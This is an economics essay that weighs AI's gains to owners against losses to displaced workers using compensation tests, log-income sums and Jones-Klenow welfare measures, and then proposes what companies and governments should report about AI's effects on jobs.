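In the example economy, the owners gain $4.68 million a year and the 80 people who lost good jobs lose $2.88 million. Even when every gain and loss is measured, deciding whether the change was worth it requires a rule for weighing them, and the rules economists use lead to opposite answers.

### The compensation test

At the end of the 1930s, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed rules for judging changes that help some people and hurt others. Kaldor's rule is that a change is an improvement if the winners could pay the losers back in full and still be better off. Under Hicks's rule, it is an improvement if the losers couldn't afford to pay the winners to give it up.

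The example economy passes both versions of the test. The owners could give the 80 workers $2.88 million and still keep $1.8 million. The workers would pay at most $2.88 million to stop the change, and the owners would want at least $4.68 million to forgo it.

The $1.8 million left over is also the growth in GDP, because every dollar of output in the example goes either to a worker or to an owner. As long as prices stay fixed, AI passes the compensation test whenever GDP rises. A company that says AI passes the test may therefore only be saying that GDP grew.

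The result could change if the test also counted losses other than pay. The test would fail if each of the 80 displaced workers valued the lost security, company and sense of purpose at more than $22,500 a year ($1.8 million ÷ 80), nearly a third of the old salary. It would probably still pass, since only a minority of people in surveys would give up any pay for more useful work. Counting the $0.84 million that free chatbots might be worth to the workers would make it easier to pass.

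The usual objection is that gains can count as outweighing losses if the winners could compensate the losers, even though they seldom do. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling argues that from the Industrial Revolution to the factory towns hurt by trade, policy "spectacularly failed to prevent deep scarring". The German evidence supports this, since unemployment insurance left most of displaced workers' losses uncovered.

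Defenders of the test reply that governments can compensate the losers through taxes and benefits, and should let the economy grow first. In the example, a tax of 62% on the owners' extra profits would cover the whole loss. The money could exist in reality too, since the federal budget improves a great deal even in Dynan and colleagues' scenario where all the gains from AI go to wealthy owners of capital. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan estimates the cost of a scheme to protect workers against disruption from AI.

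Identifying the losers is harder than raising the money to compensate them. A tax office could identify the 68 people whose pay fell from $70,000 to $40,000. But if the good jobs had disappeared through retirement, the losers would be 80 young people who were never hired, and nobody could identify them. A high tax might also discourage owners from investing in AI, which would shrink the gain that funds the compensation. The test describes what a government could achieve, so anyone who relies on it should be able to show that the losers are actually compensated.

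### Giving more weight to people with less

The compensation test treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Many economists instead add up the logarithms of people's incomes, which gives equal weight to equal percentage changes. A 10% pay cut then counts the same for a cleaner as for a banker, and a $1,000 cut counts about ten times as much for someone on $40,000 as for someone on $400,000. This method ranks outcomes the same way as Atkinson's measure with ε at 1.

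The example also assumes that everyone without a wage receives $10,000 a year in benefits, and it ignores the taxes that pay for them. If profits go to 50 owners who are not among the workers, profits per owner rise from $372,000 to $465,600. If the 1,000 workers share the profits equally, each worker's share rises from $18,600 to $23,280. Each person's contribution is the natural logarithm of new income ÷ old income. Someone whose income falls from $70,000 to $40,000 contributes −0.56, and 68 such people contribute −38.1 in total.

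| Group | Income if 50 outsiders own the firms | Change in sum | Income if the workers own them equally | Change in sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 who kept good jobs | $70,000, unchanged | 0 | $88,600 → $93,280 | +1.0 |
| 68 who moved to worse jobs | $70,000 → $40,000 | −38.1 | $88,600 → $63,280 | −22.9 |
| 12 who left the labour force | $70,000 → $10,000 | −23.4 | $88,600 → $33,280 | −11.8 |
| 860 who earned $40,000 throughout | $40,000, unchanged | 0 | $58,600 → $63,280 | +66.1 |
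| 40 unemployed throughout | $10,000, unchanged | 0 | $28,600 → $33,280 | +6.1 |
| 50 outside owners | $372,000 → $465,600 | +11.2 | – | – |
| Total (rounded) | | −50 | | +39 |

The change is as bad as cutting everybody's income by 4.7% if outsiders own the firms, but as good as raising everybody's income by 3.9% if the workers own them. In both cases GDP grows by 3% and the same 80 people lose their jobs. If workers split part of the profits equally, the gains and losses balance when that part is a little under 40%. The United States is closer to the case with outside owners, since the richest tenth of households own most stock.

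A stricter rule looks only at the poorest people. With outside owners it finds no change at all, because the poorest still receive $10,000.

The sum of logarithms also ranks ways of paying compensation. Suppose outside owners keep the firms, and the government taxes $2.88 million of their profits. If it restores the 80 losers to their old incomes, the sum ends about 5 above its starting level. If it divides the same money among all 1,000 workers, each gets $2,880 and the sum ends about 22 above that level, although the 68 who changed jobs recover less than a tenth of what they lost.

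That odd-looking result follows from the rule, which treats a worker whose pay has fallen to $40,000 exactly like most of the 1,000 workers, who earned that much all along. Like pay percentiles, the rule gives no weight to the loss itself. People who think workers have a claim to what they used to earn need a separate measure of individual losses, such as the average pay cut among the displaced.

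### Jones and Klenow's measure

Income leaves out how long people live and how much they work. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, combine consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality in one figure. They imagine someone who will live as a randomly chosen person in a country, without knowing whether that life will be rich or poor, long or short. Then they ask what fraction of American consumption would make this person equally content to live a random American life. In the simplest version, the answer, λ, comes from:

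log λ = u × (e − e₀) ÷ e₀ + log (c ÷ c₀) + (v − v₀) − ½ × (σ² − σ₀²)

Here e is life expectancy, u is the value of a year of life, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure and σ² measures how unequal consumption is. The small zeros mark American values. Inequality lowers the score because of the logarithms, as in the example economy.

France shows how much the extra terms matter. In 2005, its income per person was 67% of the American level. The French consumed a smaller share of their income, which lowers their score by 15 log points (hundredths of a logarithm). Longer lives add about 15.5 points, shorter working hours 8, more equal consumption 10 and more evenly spread working hours 12. The net gain is 31 points, which raises France's score to 92% of the American level (67.2 × e^0.312 ≈ 92).

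Across 13 countries, this measure typically differs from GDP per person by about 35%, far more than any plausible effect of AI on GDP so far. An economist could reasonably ask whether the extra work of calculating it is worthwhile, since the correlation between the two measures is 0.98. But the correlation is so high because the richest of these countries has more than 60 times the income of the poorest.

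The treatment of leisure causes trouble when people lose their jobs. Jones and Klenow count every waking hour not spent in paid work as leisure or work at home, and value it as:

v = −7.1 × (hours worked in a year ÷ 5,840)²

The 5,840 is the number of hours in a year, counting 16 hours a day. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year scores −0.83, and someone who works none scores 0. Losing a full-time job therefore adds 0.83, the same gain as having 2.3 times as much to spend. By this arithmetic, a person who loses a full-time job is better off if benefits replace more than 43% of the old wage.

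Counting free time as a gain would add 12 × 0.83, or about 10, to the sum of logarithms for the 12 people who left the labour force. With outside owners, the total would be −40 instead of −50. Free time would offset a fifth of the loss, while the 68 people who moved to other full-time jobs would add nothing. However, evidence that unemployment makes people unhappier than the lost income can explain suggests that being out of work adds to the loss.

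Jones and Klenow built the measure to compare whole countries. In *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (2016), they explain that it assumes only a worker with average American hours and pay is choosing freely between work and leisure. They also warn that it handles periods of transition badly, because it treats one year's pattern of consumption and hours as if it would last a lifetime. An analyst applying it to AI could give no leisure credit to anyone who wants a job.

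Jones and Klenow's measure captures how working hours are shared out, which simpler sums miss. Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026) reports an economist's claim that 40% unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. The total hours are equal, but in Jones and Klenow's formula each extra hour a person works lowers welfare more than the one before, so it is better to share the hours out. If everyone works 1,200 hours, the average utility from leisure is −0.30. If 60% of people work 2,000 hours and the rest work none, it is −0.50. The difference is equivalent to about 22% more consumption for everybody, even if the unemployed lose no income.

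### One index or many indicators

In 2009 a French government commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged statisticians to shift their emphasis from production to people's well-being. It recommended a set of separate indicators to track whether well-being can last, and asked statistical offices to supply data from which others could build indices.

The latest attempt to put such ideas into practice is *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP. The group proposes 31 indicators and argues that judging AI only by its contribution to GDP "would be myopic". The indicators cover peace, human rights and the environment as well as incomes, health, education, trust and loneliness. Nearly half come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which means many countries already collect them.

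Several of the indicators would change in the example economy. With outside owners, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.32 to 0.36. The group's broad measure of people who want more work also rises if the 12 leavers still want jobs. But the 31 indicators include neither median pay nor job quality, and none shows what workers without a degree earn. The group encourages countries to break the figures down by social group and add their own measures, and a country worried about AI would have to do both.

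Separate indicators can't show whether a country is better off when some improve and others worsen. The group acknowledges this, and says GDP is influential partly because it is a single number that is easy to understand. People it consulted warned that GDP could remain the default if the alternative is too complicated. The group therefore recommends developing a few headline indices, but its members could not agree on any. Of the two options in its report, one adjusts average disposable income for inequality, and the other also lowers the result for poor performance in areas such as health.

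The first option shows why agreement is difficult. The group lists several inequality measures that the option could use, including the Gini coefficient and the income share of the richest 1%. In the example economy with outside owners, average income including benefits rises from $57,524 to $59,352. Multiplying it by 1 minus the Gini coefficient gives a fall of 2.4%. Multiplying it by 1 minus the share of the richest 1% gives a rise of 1.7%, because most of the damage was in the middle of the income distribution. A government free to choose the formula after seeing the data could report either a rise or a fall.

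Analysts have the same freedom in choosing weights. The UN's Human Development Index gives health, education and income equal weight, which the group calls transparent but essentially arbitrary. Experts can set the weights, but the results depend on which experts are chosen. Statistical methods that derive weights from the data still involve a value judgement but make it harder to see. Asking people which trade-offs they would accept is the most defensible approach, but their answers are hard to collect.

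A gain in one part of an index can also hide an unrelated loss in another. According to Jones and Klenow, American welfare grew by 3.1% a year between 1984 and 2006, faster than income. Longer life expectancy added about 0.9 points a year, while longer working hours and rising inequality took away 0.4. By the French comparison, one extra year of life expectancy is worth nearly 6% of consumption, so a medical advance that added a year would more than cancel the 4.7% loss in the example economy. Counting that advance against the loss would be fair if AI had produced it, but not if it had nothing to do with AI.

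A government with many indicators can easily report only the ones that improved. If 31 indicators moved up and down at random, about 15 would improve in any year. A government can also improve an indicator without improving what it is meant to measure. One of the 31 is the share of young people who are not in work, education or training, and enrolling them in any course lowers it, whether or not the course leads to a job. Several of the indicators are also two to four years old when they are published, so a minister could defend the effects of AI in 2026 with figures from 2023.

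A fixed-weight index and a set of separate indicators work best together. The index makes it harder to ignore the bad indicators, and the separate figures show which component moved the index. For a claim about AI, a few pay and job measures alongside one inequality-adjusted income figure would be more useful than all 31 indicators.

### What should policy aim for?

Governments could accept the same measurements and still disagree about what to do, because they want different things from the economy.

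Gene Sperling supports full employment for more reasons than the bargaining power that a tight job market gives workers. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) objects to plans that would give every American an equal cash payment or an equal stake in AI companies. Sperling argues that such plans undervalue the purpose and company people find in work, would use up the money needed to create jobs, and would miss the chance to fill unmet needs in care and education. Sperling points to the Civilian Conservation Corps, which hired unemployed young men in the 1930s even though giving them cash might have been much cheaper. Its members lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives.

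According to the earlier essay, universal payments would cost more than $3 trillion a year under the scheme proposed by the presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and about $3.6 trillion under one proposed by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Sperling estimates that it would cost roughly $1 trillion less to fund 20 million publicly supported jobs at $75,000 each, together with payments to parents, wage bonuses and help for displaced workers.

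Twenty million jobs is nearly three times the number of Americans now unemployed, so the plan makes sense only after enormous job losses or if it draws people out of worse jobs. It is expensive on a small scale too. Giving all 80 displaced workers in the example economy jobs at $75,000 would cost $6 million a year, more than the owners gained, though the country would receive care or teaching in return. Full employment is also a weak goal if the unemployment rate defines it, since unemployment in the example economy is 4.0% both before and after the workers are displaced. Sperling's version avoids this problem because it requires the jobs to pay decently.

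Supporters of sharing income and ownership start from the possibility that there won't be enough well-paid work. Sperling agrees that a country would need some way to spread very concentrated gains. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises an essay by Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell, who argue that once AI can fully replace labour, wealth will pile up with whoever is rich at that moment. They see a worldwide progressive tax on capital as the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The technology writer Ben Thompson replies that people will still prefer things made by other people, so human work will keep its value.

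The change from −50 to +39 in the example is the best argument for sharing ownership, because only who owns the firms differs. Sharing ownership does little for the displaced, who still lose far more than their neighbours gain. The figures also leave out whatever work gave them besides pay.

A third group would change the technology itself. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue that how good an innovation is for workers depends on whether it makes them more useful or replaces them, how well paid the affected workers are, and how much labour goes into the products concerned. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) gave the example of an intelligent assistant that makes its user more productive. An insurer could buy such an assistant for its adjusters, or a system that settles claims without them.

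Suppose the example economy could have had such an assistant instead. It raises GDP by only 1%, and everyone's wages and profits rise by 1% with it. The compensation test prefers the AI that replaces people, which leaves a surplus of $1.8 million against $0.6 million for the assistant. The sum of logarithms, with outside owners, depends on whether the government redistributes:

| Technology | What happens to the gains | Change in sum |
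|---|---|---|
| Replaces 80 people, GDP up 3% | Owners keep them | −50 |
| Replaces 80 people, GDP up 3% | Government pays the 80 losers in full | +5 |
| Assists everyone, GDP up 1% | Wages and profits rise equally | +10 |
| Replaces 80 people, GDP up 3% | Government pays all 1,000 workers equally | +22 |

The weaker technology is much better if nobody redistributes, but the government should take the stronger one if it can tax and share the gains at no cost. Korinek and Stiglitz reach the same conclusion more generally, finding that steering technology is worth more where safety nets work badly. They also find that steering becomes more useful as technology makes labour less valuable, until a certain point, after which redistribution does more good. Innovation should then aim at human well-being instead of workers' productivity.

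How far governments should steer technology depends partly on their values. Korinek (2020) showed this in lecture slides with a model of one worker and one owner. The more weight the government gives the worker, the more it should favour inventions that raise wages relative to income from capital. In practice, officials may struggle to identify these inventions, because the same AI system can draft an adjuster's letters or do the adjuster's job. A government would therefore often have to influence how employers use AI, for example through taxes on labour and equipment, as well as what companies invent.

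People who put growth first think all this risks blocking the gains. Pethokoukis writes in *Brace yourself* that "jobs are not the goal of an economy," and he regards job losses as a sign that the technology is doing something real. AEI's *The End of Work?* argues that cheaper tools tend to create demand, and gives the example of film special effects, which employ more people now than before computer graphics. In the long run, higher productivity has raised wages and living standards for most people. But the UN group notes that during the Industrial Revolution, many people's living standards stagnated for decades before they rose.

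How long displaced workers would wait to catch up depends on how much AI speeds up growth. Suppose everyone's pay would have grown by 2% a year without AI and grows by 3% with it. The 860 people on $40,000 are ahead from the first year. Someone who fell from $70,000 to $40,000 needs about 57 years to catch up with what the old job would have paid, which is longer than a career. If pay with AI grew by 10% a year, the rate Nadella chose as a benchmark, catching up would take a little over seven years. The case for growth first is therefore strong if growth is very fast and wages keep up with it. In the extreme scenario for 2030, wages don't keep up.

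Governments can pursue more than one aim. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) combines four groups of policies, brakes, steers, buffers and shifts, in one framework. EPI would add workers' bargaining power, which full employment also strengthens. The aims compete mainly for money. The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) calls for a mass employment programme funded by taxing AI, and money spent on those wages could not also be paid out as a dividend.

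## What a company or government should publish to support the claim

A government that has to choose between a jobs programme and an AI dividend needs to know who is losing work and what happens to them. The headline figures don't show this, so a company or government that calls AI beneficial should also publish results for workers.

### Specifying the claim

Suppose an insurer announces that AI has raised the number of claims it settles per employee by 20%. Nobody can judge whether workers benefited unless the insurer explains what it compared, whom it counted and over what period.

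The comparison should be with what would have happened without AI. If the insurer installed the system in half its offices in 2025 and in the rest in 2026, it can compare the two halves in 2025. If claims per employee rose by 20% that year in the offices with AI and 12% in the others, AI accounts for about 8 percentage points of the increase.

The results should cover everyone who worked for the insurer at the start, including contractors and people who have since left. If the insurer had 1,000 employees and now has 850, a pay survey of the 850 leaves out the people most likely to have lost income. The results should start at least a year before the insurer introduced AI and continue for several years afterwards, because it takes that long to learn whether displaced workers' losses last.

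### The reporting table

The table lists the results that should accompany a national claim, with a regular US source for each. A company could take pay, hires and departures from its own payroll records.

| Measure | US source | How often | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay by percentile | Household survey behind the unemployment rate | Quarterly | Long-term changes in one person's pay |
| Hires and layoffs | Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Monthly | Occupations, and posts that firms leave empty |
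| Good jobs by education | Official occupational pay survey, combined with household surveys | Yearly | Contractors' pay |
| Moves between pay bands | Linked payroll records | Quarterly, four to six months late | Occupations and contractors |
| Displaced workers' later pay | Supplement to the household survey | Every two years | People whom firms never hired |
| Job satisfaction and quality | Gallup's job quality survey | Yearly since 2025 | People without work |
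| Employers' use of AI | Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks | How much firms use AI, and what happens to their staff |

The linked payroll records come from the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics programme, in which the Census Bureau combines the wage reports that employers send to states. They are the best US source for pay after a layoff because they track each person across employers.

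Only the last row of the table concerns AI, and the Census Bureau has not linked it to the others, although Equitable Growth points out that the bureau holds both the survey answers and the payroll records. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of a meeting held by its statistics committee, notes that household surveys collect little about people's employers, while business surveys generally don't collect occupations. Regular federal statistics therefore can't show whether claims clerks at insurers that adopted AI now earn less than clerks at insurers that didn't.

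The Census Bureau's survey on AI use is also easy to misread. Goldschlag (2026) explains in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that only 10% to 15% of firms respond. In November 2025 the bureau switched from asking about AI used to produce goods and services to asking about AI used in any business function. The reported share of firms using AI jumped from 10% to 17%, mostly because of the new wording rather than rapid adoption. Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached a quarter.

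More than 95% of firms in the survey report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. But the survey counts each firm once, whether it has two employees or 50,000, so a few very large employers could cut many jobs without noticeably lowering the 95%. Very large employers were also more likely to use AI. According to the American Economic Association, 44.2% of US businesses with at least 25,000 employees used it in 2021, compared with 4.8% of all US businesses.

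Goldschlag recommends linking the AI survey to the payroll records and adding occupations to those records, either from tax returns or from the states. Washington State already requires employers to report occupations. Brookings warns that each state has expanded its wage records differently, which burdens employers that operate in several states, and it suggests a federal standard.

Official data can also miss the jobs that AI creates. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* raises this problem about new technologies in general. No US occupation code is specific to AI, and the next revision of the codes is not due until 2028. A report that counted lost clerical jobs but had no category for new kinds of work would make AI's effect on jobs look worse than it is.

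### Data from outside the United States

Some countries have the same problems. In the UK, response rates fell so far that the country stopped publishing its labour force survey results, at least for a time (World Economic Forum, 2026). Denmark has the most useful data. Humlum and Vestergaard could connect workers' answers about chatbots to their official pay records, a link that American statistics lack.

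In 2026 Yotzov and colleagues, whose work Goldschlag summarises, published a survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. Around 90% of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the past three years, but only about 40% expected no effect over the next three. Three central banks and a university collaborated on the survey, which shows that researchers can ask firms in several countries the same questions. But executives' expectations are not evidence of job losses, and the survey doesn't show what happened to workers' pay.

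### What AI companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish studies of how people use their products. The first Anthropic Economic Index, in 2025, sorted Claude conversations by work task. Goldschlag reports that software development and writing made up about half of usage, and that 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT found that writing was the most common task at work.

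These studies count tasks but don't track what happens to workers. If an insurer's staff use Claude to draft 500 letters a day, the count is the same whether the clerks now spend more time with customers, go home earlier or have lost their jobs. Anthropic's split between automation and assistance has the same limit, because it measures how much of a task the user hands over, not whether the employer then cuts a job. Counts of tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for, are even less informative, since a longer answer uses more tokens without replacing more work.

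Usage data can help researchers decide where to look. Headline figures are a poor guide even to that. Chopra (2026) compared US states in *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up* and found that GDP, income per head and unemployment each explained only about 5% of the differences in how far AI's abilities overlap with the skills workers use. However, a state with a large overlap has not necessarily lost jobs.

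AI companies can't follow their customers' former employees, but they know which businesses buy their products and how much each one uses them. Goldschlag proposes that AI companies share this data with statistical agencies, which could match it to payroll records under existing confidentiality rules. A company that wants credit for helping workers could do this now, and the matched data would be better evidence than another count of conversations.

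### Duties to disclose job changes

Some US states require larger employers to disclose when AI contributes to mass layoffs. The requirement falls under state laws on advance notice of such layoffs, often called WARN laws. Several federal proposals would go further, but Congress has not passed them.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notices | Whether automation contributed, and which technology | In use since March 2025 |
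| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs are connected to AI | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Which job functions AI will take over | Law, in force from July 2027 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Layoffs, hires, unfilled vacancies and retraining due to AI | Before Congress |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Voluntary data on how people use AI | Before Congress |

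New York asks employers to tick a box on their layoff notices if automation contributed, but the results are discouraging. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year and none cited AI, according to the National Law Review. Yet employers across the country blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts between January and November 2026, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The counts cover different places and periods, so they don't prove that New York employers concealed anything. But employers may be more willing to mention AI to investors than on a form that goes to a state labour department.

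California's law will require more detail. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the law applies when AI "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses. Notices must name the job functions that AI will take over, according to CalMatters, and the state will publish quarterly summaries. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law doesn't change which employers and layoffs are covered.

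These laws do little about jobs that firms stop filling. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the state's bill would have covered employers that permanently stop hiring for a role because of AI, but Littler's and Xinhua's summaries of the signed law mention only layoffs, relocations and closures or terminations. Layoff notices also leave out remote workers, contractors and small employers, according to Equitable Growth.

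The federal Clarity Act would provide more of the missing data. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced it in November 2025, and three House members followed in June 2026. Employers would report every quarter how many vacancies they had left unfilled largely because of AI, as well as layoffs, hires and retraining, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026). But the reports wouldn't show what the affected workers went on to earn.

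Congress also attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget calling on the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track jobs lost, created and displaced because of AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) reports that nine senators wrote to the statistical agencies in the spring to press for better data.

### Filling in the table for one claim

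The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which Warner introduced with Senator Ted Budd in April, states in its findings that research shows AI improving productivity and "contributing positively to aggregate economic growth". The bill gives no size, period or comparison for these effects. Its claim can be checked against the table below, which uses the best evidence available in December 2026.

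| Measure | Recent US result | Part attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | Up 4.3% (annual rate), third quarter | Data-centre building had raised GDP by about 0.3% |
| Labour productivity | Up 2.4% over the year to the third quarter | Small so far |
| Pay by percentile | After inflation, median up slightly and 90th percentile down about 3%, year to second quarter | Empty |
| Hires | Employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew 8 to 18 points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed | Some of the gap |
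| Layoffs | About 680,000 announced cuts, January to November | 21%, by employers' own account |
| Good jobs by education | 28% of employees with at most a high-school education and 47% with a bachelor's degree had quality jobs in 2025 | Empty |
| Moves between pay bands | About 3% of workers without a degree moved towards better-paid work in an average year, 2015–24 | Empty |
| Displaced workers' later pay | Official survey has no question about AI | Empty |
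| Job satisfaction and quality | 41% of workers had quality jobs in early 2026, about the same as in 2025 | Empty |

The claim about growth is true if it means that AI has added a little to GDP. Some evidence from individual workplaces supports the claim about productivity. The American Economic Association cites a firm where an AI assistant helped new and less skilled customer service workers solve more problems per hour but made little difference to experienced staff. But the five empty cells cover most of what a worker without a degree would want to know. Nobody can use the bill's claim to show that such workers have benefited, though the empty cells aren't evidence of harm either. Warner and Budd acknowledge part of the problem in their next finding, that policymakers lack timely, standardised information on how AI affects "productivity, skills, and workforce outcomes".

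### What better reporting would cost

Detailed figures can reveal information about individuals. If an insurer has six clerks without a degree and publishes their pay by percentile, colleagues could work out what the best-paid one earns. The Census Bureau already withholds about 28% of the state-level figures in its AI survey to protect confidentiality. A company could combine small groups or report over two years, but its figures would then take longer to show a loss.

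The Workforce Transparency Act would bar participants from submitting performance data about particular employers, and bar the Labor Department from publishing anything that identified who had supplied the data. These rules would protect AI companies' customers, but they would also prevent anyone from using the data to check an individual company's claim.

Small samples cause errors as well as privacy problems. If a survey includes 50 young programmers, one more person out of work raises their unemployment rate by two percentage points. Payroll records avoid the problem because they cover millions of people.

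Businesses and governments also have to pay for the reporting. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The California Senate Appropriations Committee estimated in *SB 951* (2026) that an earlier version would cost the state $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year afterwards, which is small for a state of California's size. Goldschlag would limit the burden on firms by taking occupations from existing records instead of asking firms for them in the monthly survey of hires and layoffs.

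Voluntary reporting costs firms less but can give a misleading total. The American Economic Association warns that firms that cut jobs after adopting AI may be less willing to share data. Suppose ten firms each cut 100 jobs and ten others each add 50, a net loss of 500. If two of the firms that cut jobs and eight of the firms that added them publish their figures, the published total is a gain of 200.

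Firms can manipulate compulsory reporting too, especially if it asks why they cut jobs. An employer can blame falling demand, move work to a contractor or wait for people to retire. Even honest answers get less reliable over time, as Goldschlag points out, because a firm that has reorganised around AI can no longer tell which changes AI caused. A better rule would require every large firm to report its hires, departures and starting pay by occupation, whatever the reason for any change. Outside researchers could then estimate AI's effect by comparing firms. Employers could still distort the figures by relabelling jobs or using contractors, so the rule should cover contractors, and auditors should check job titles against payroll.
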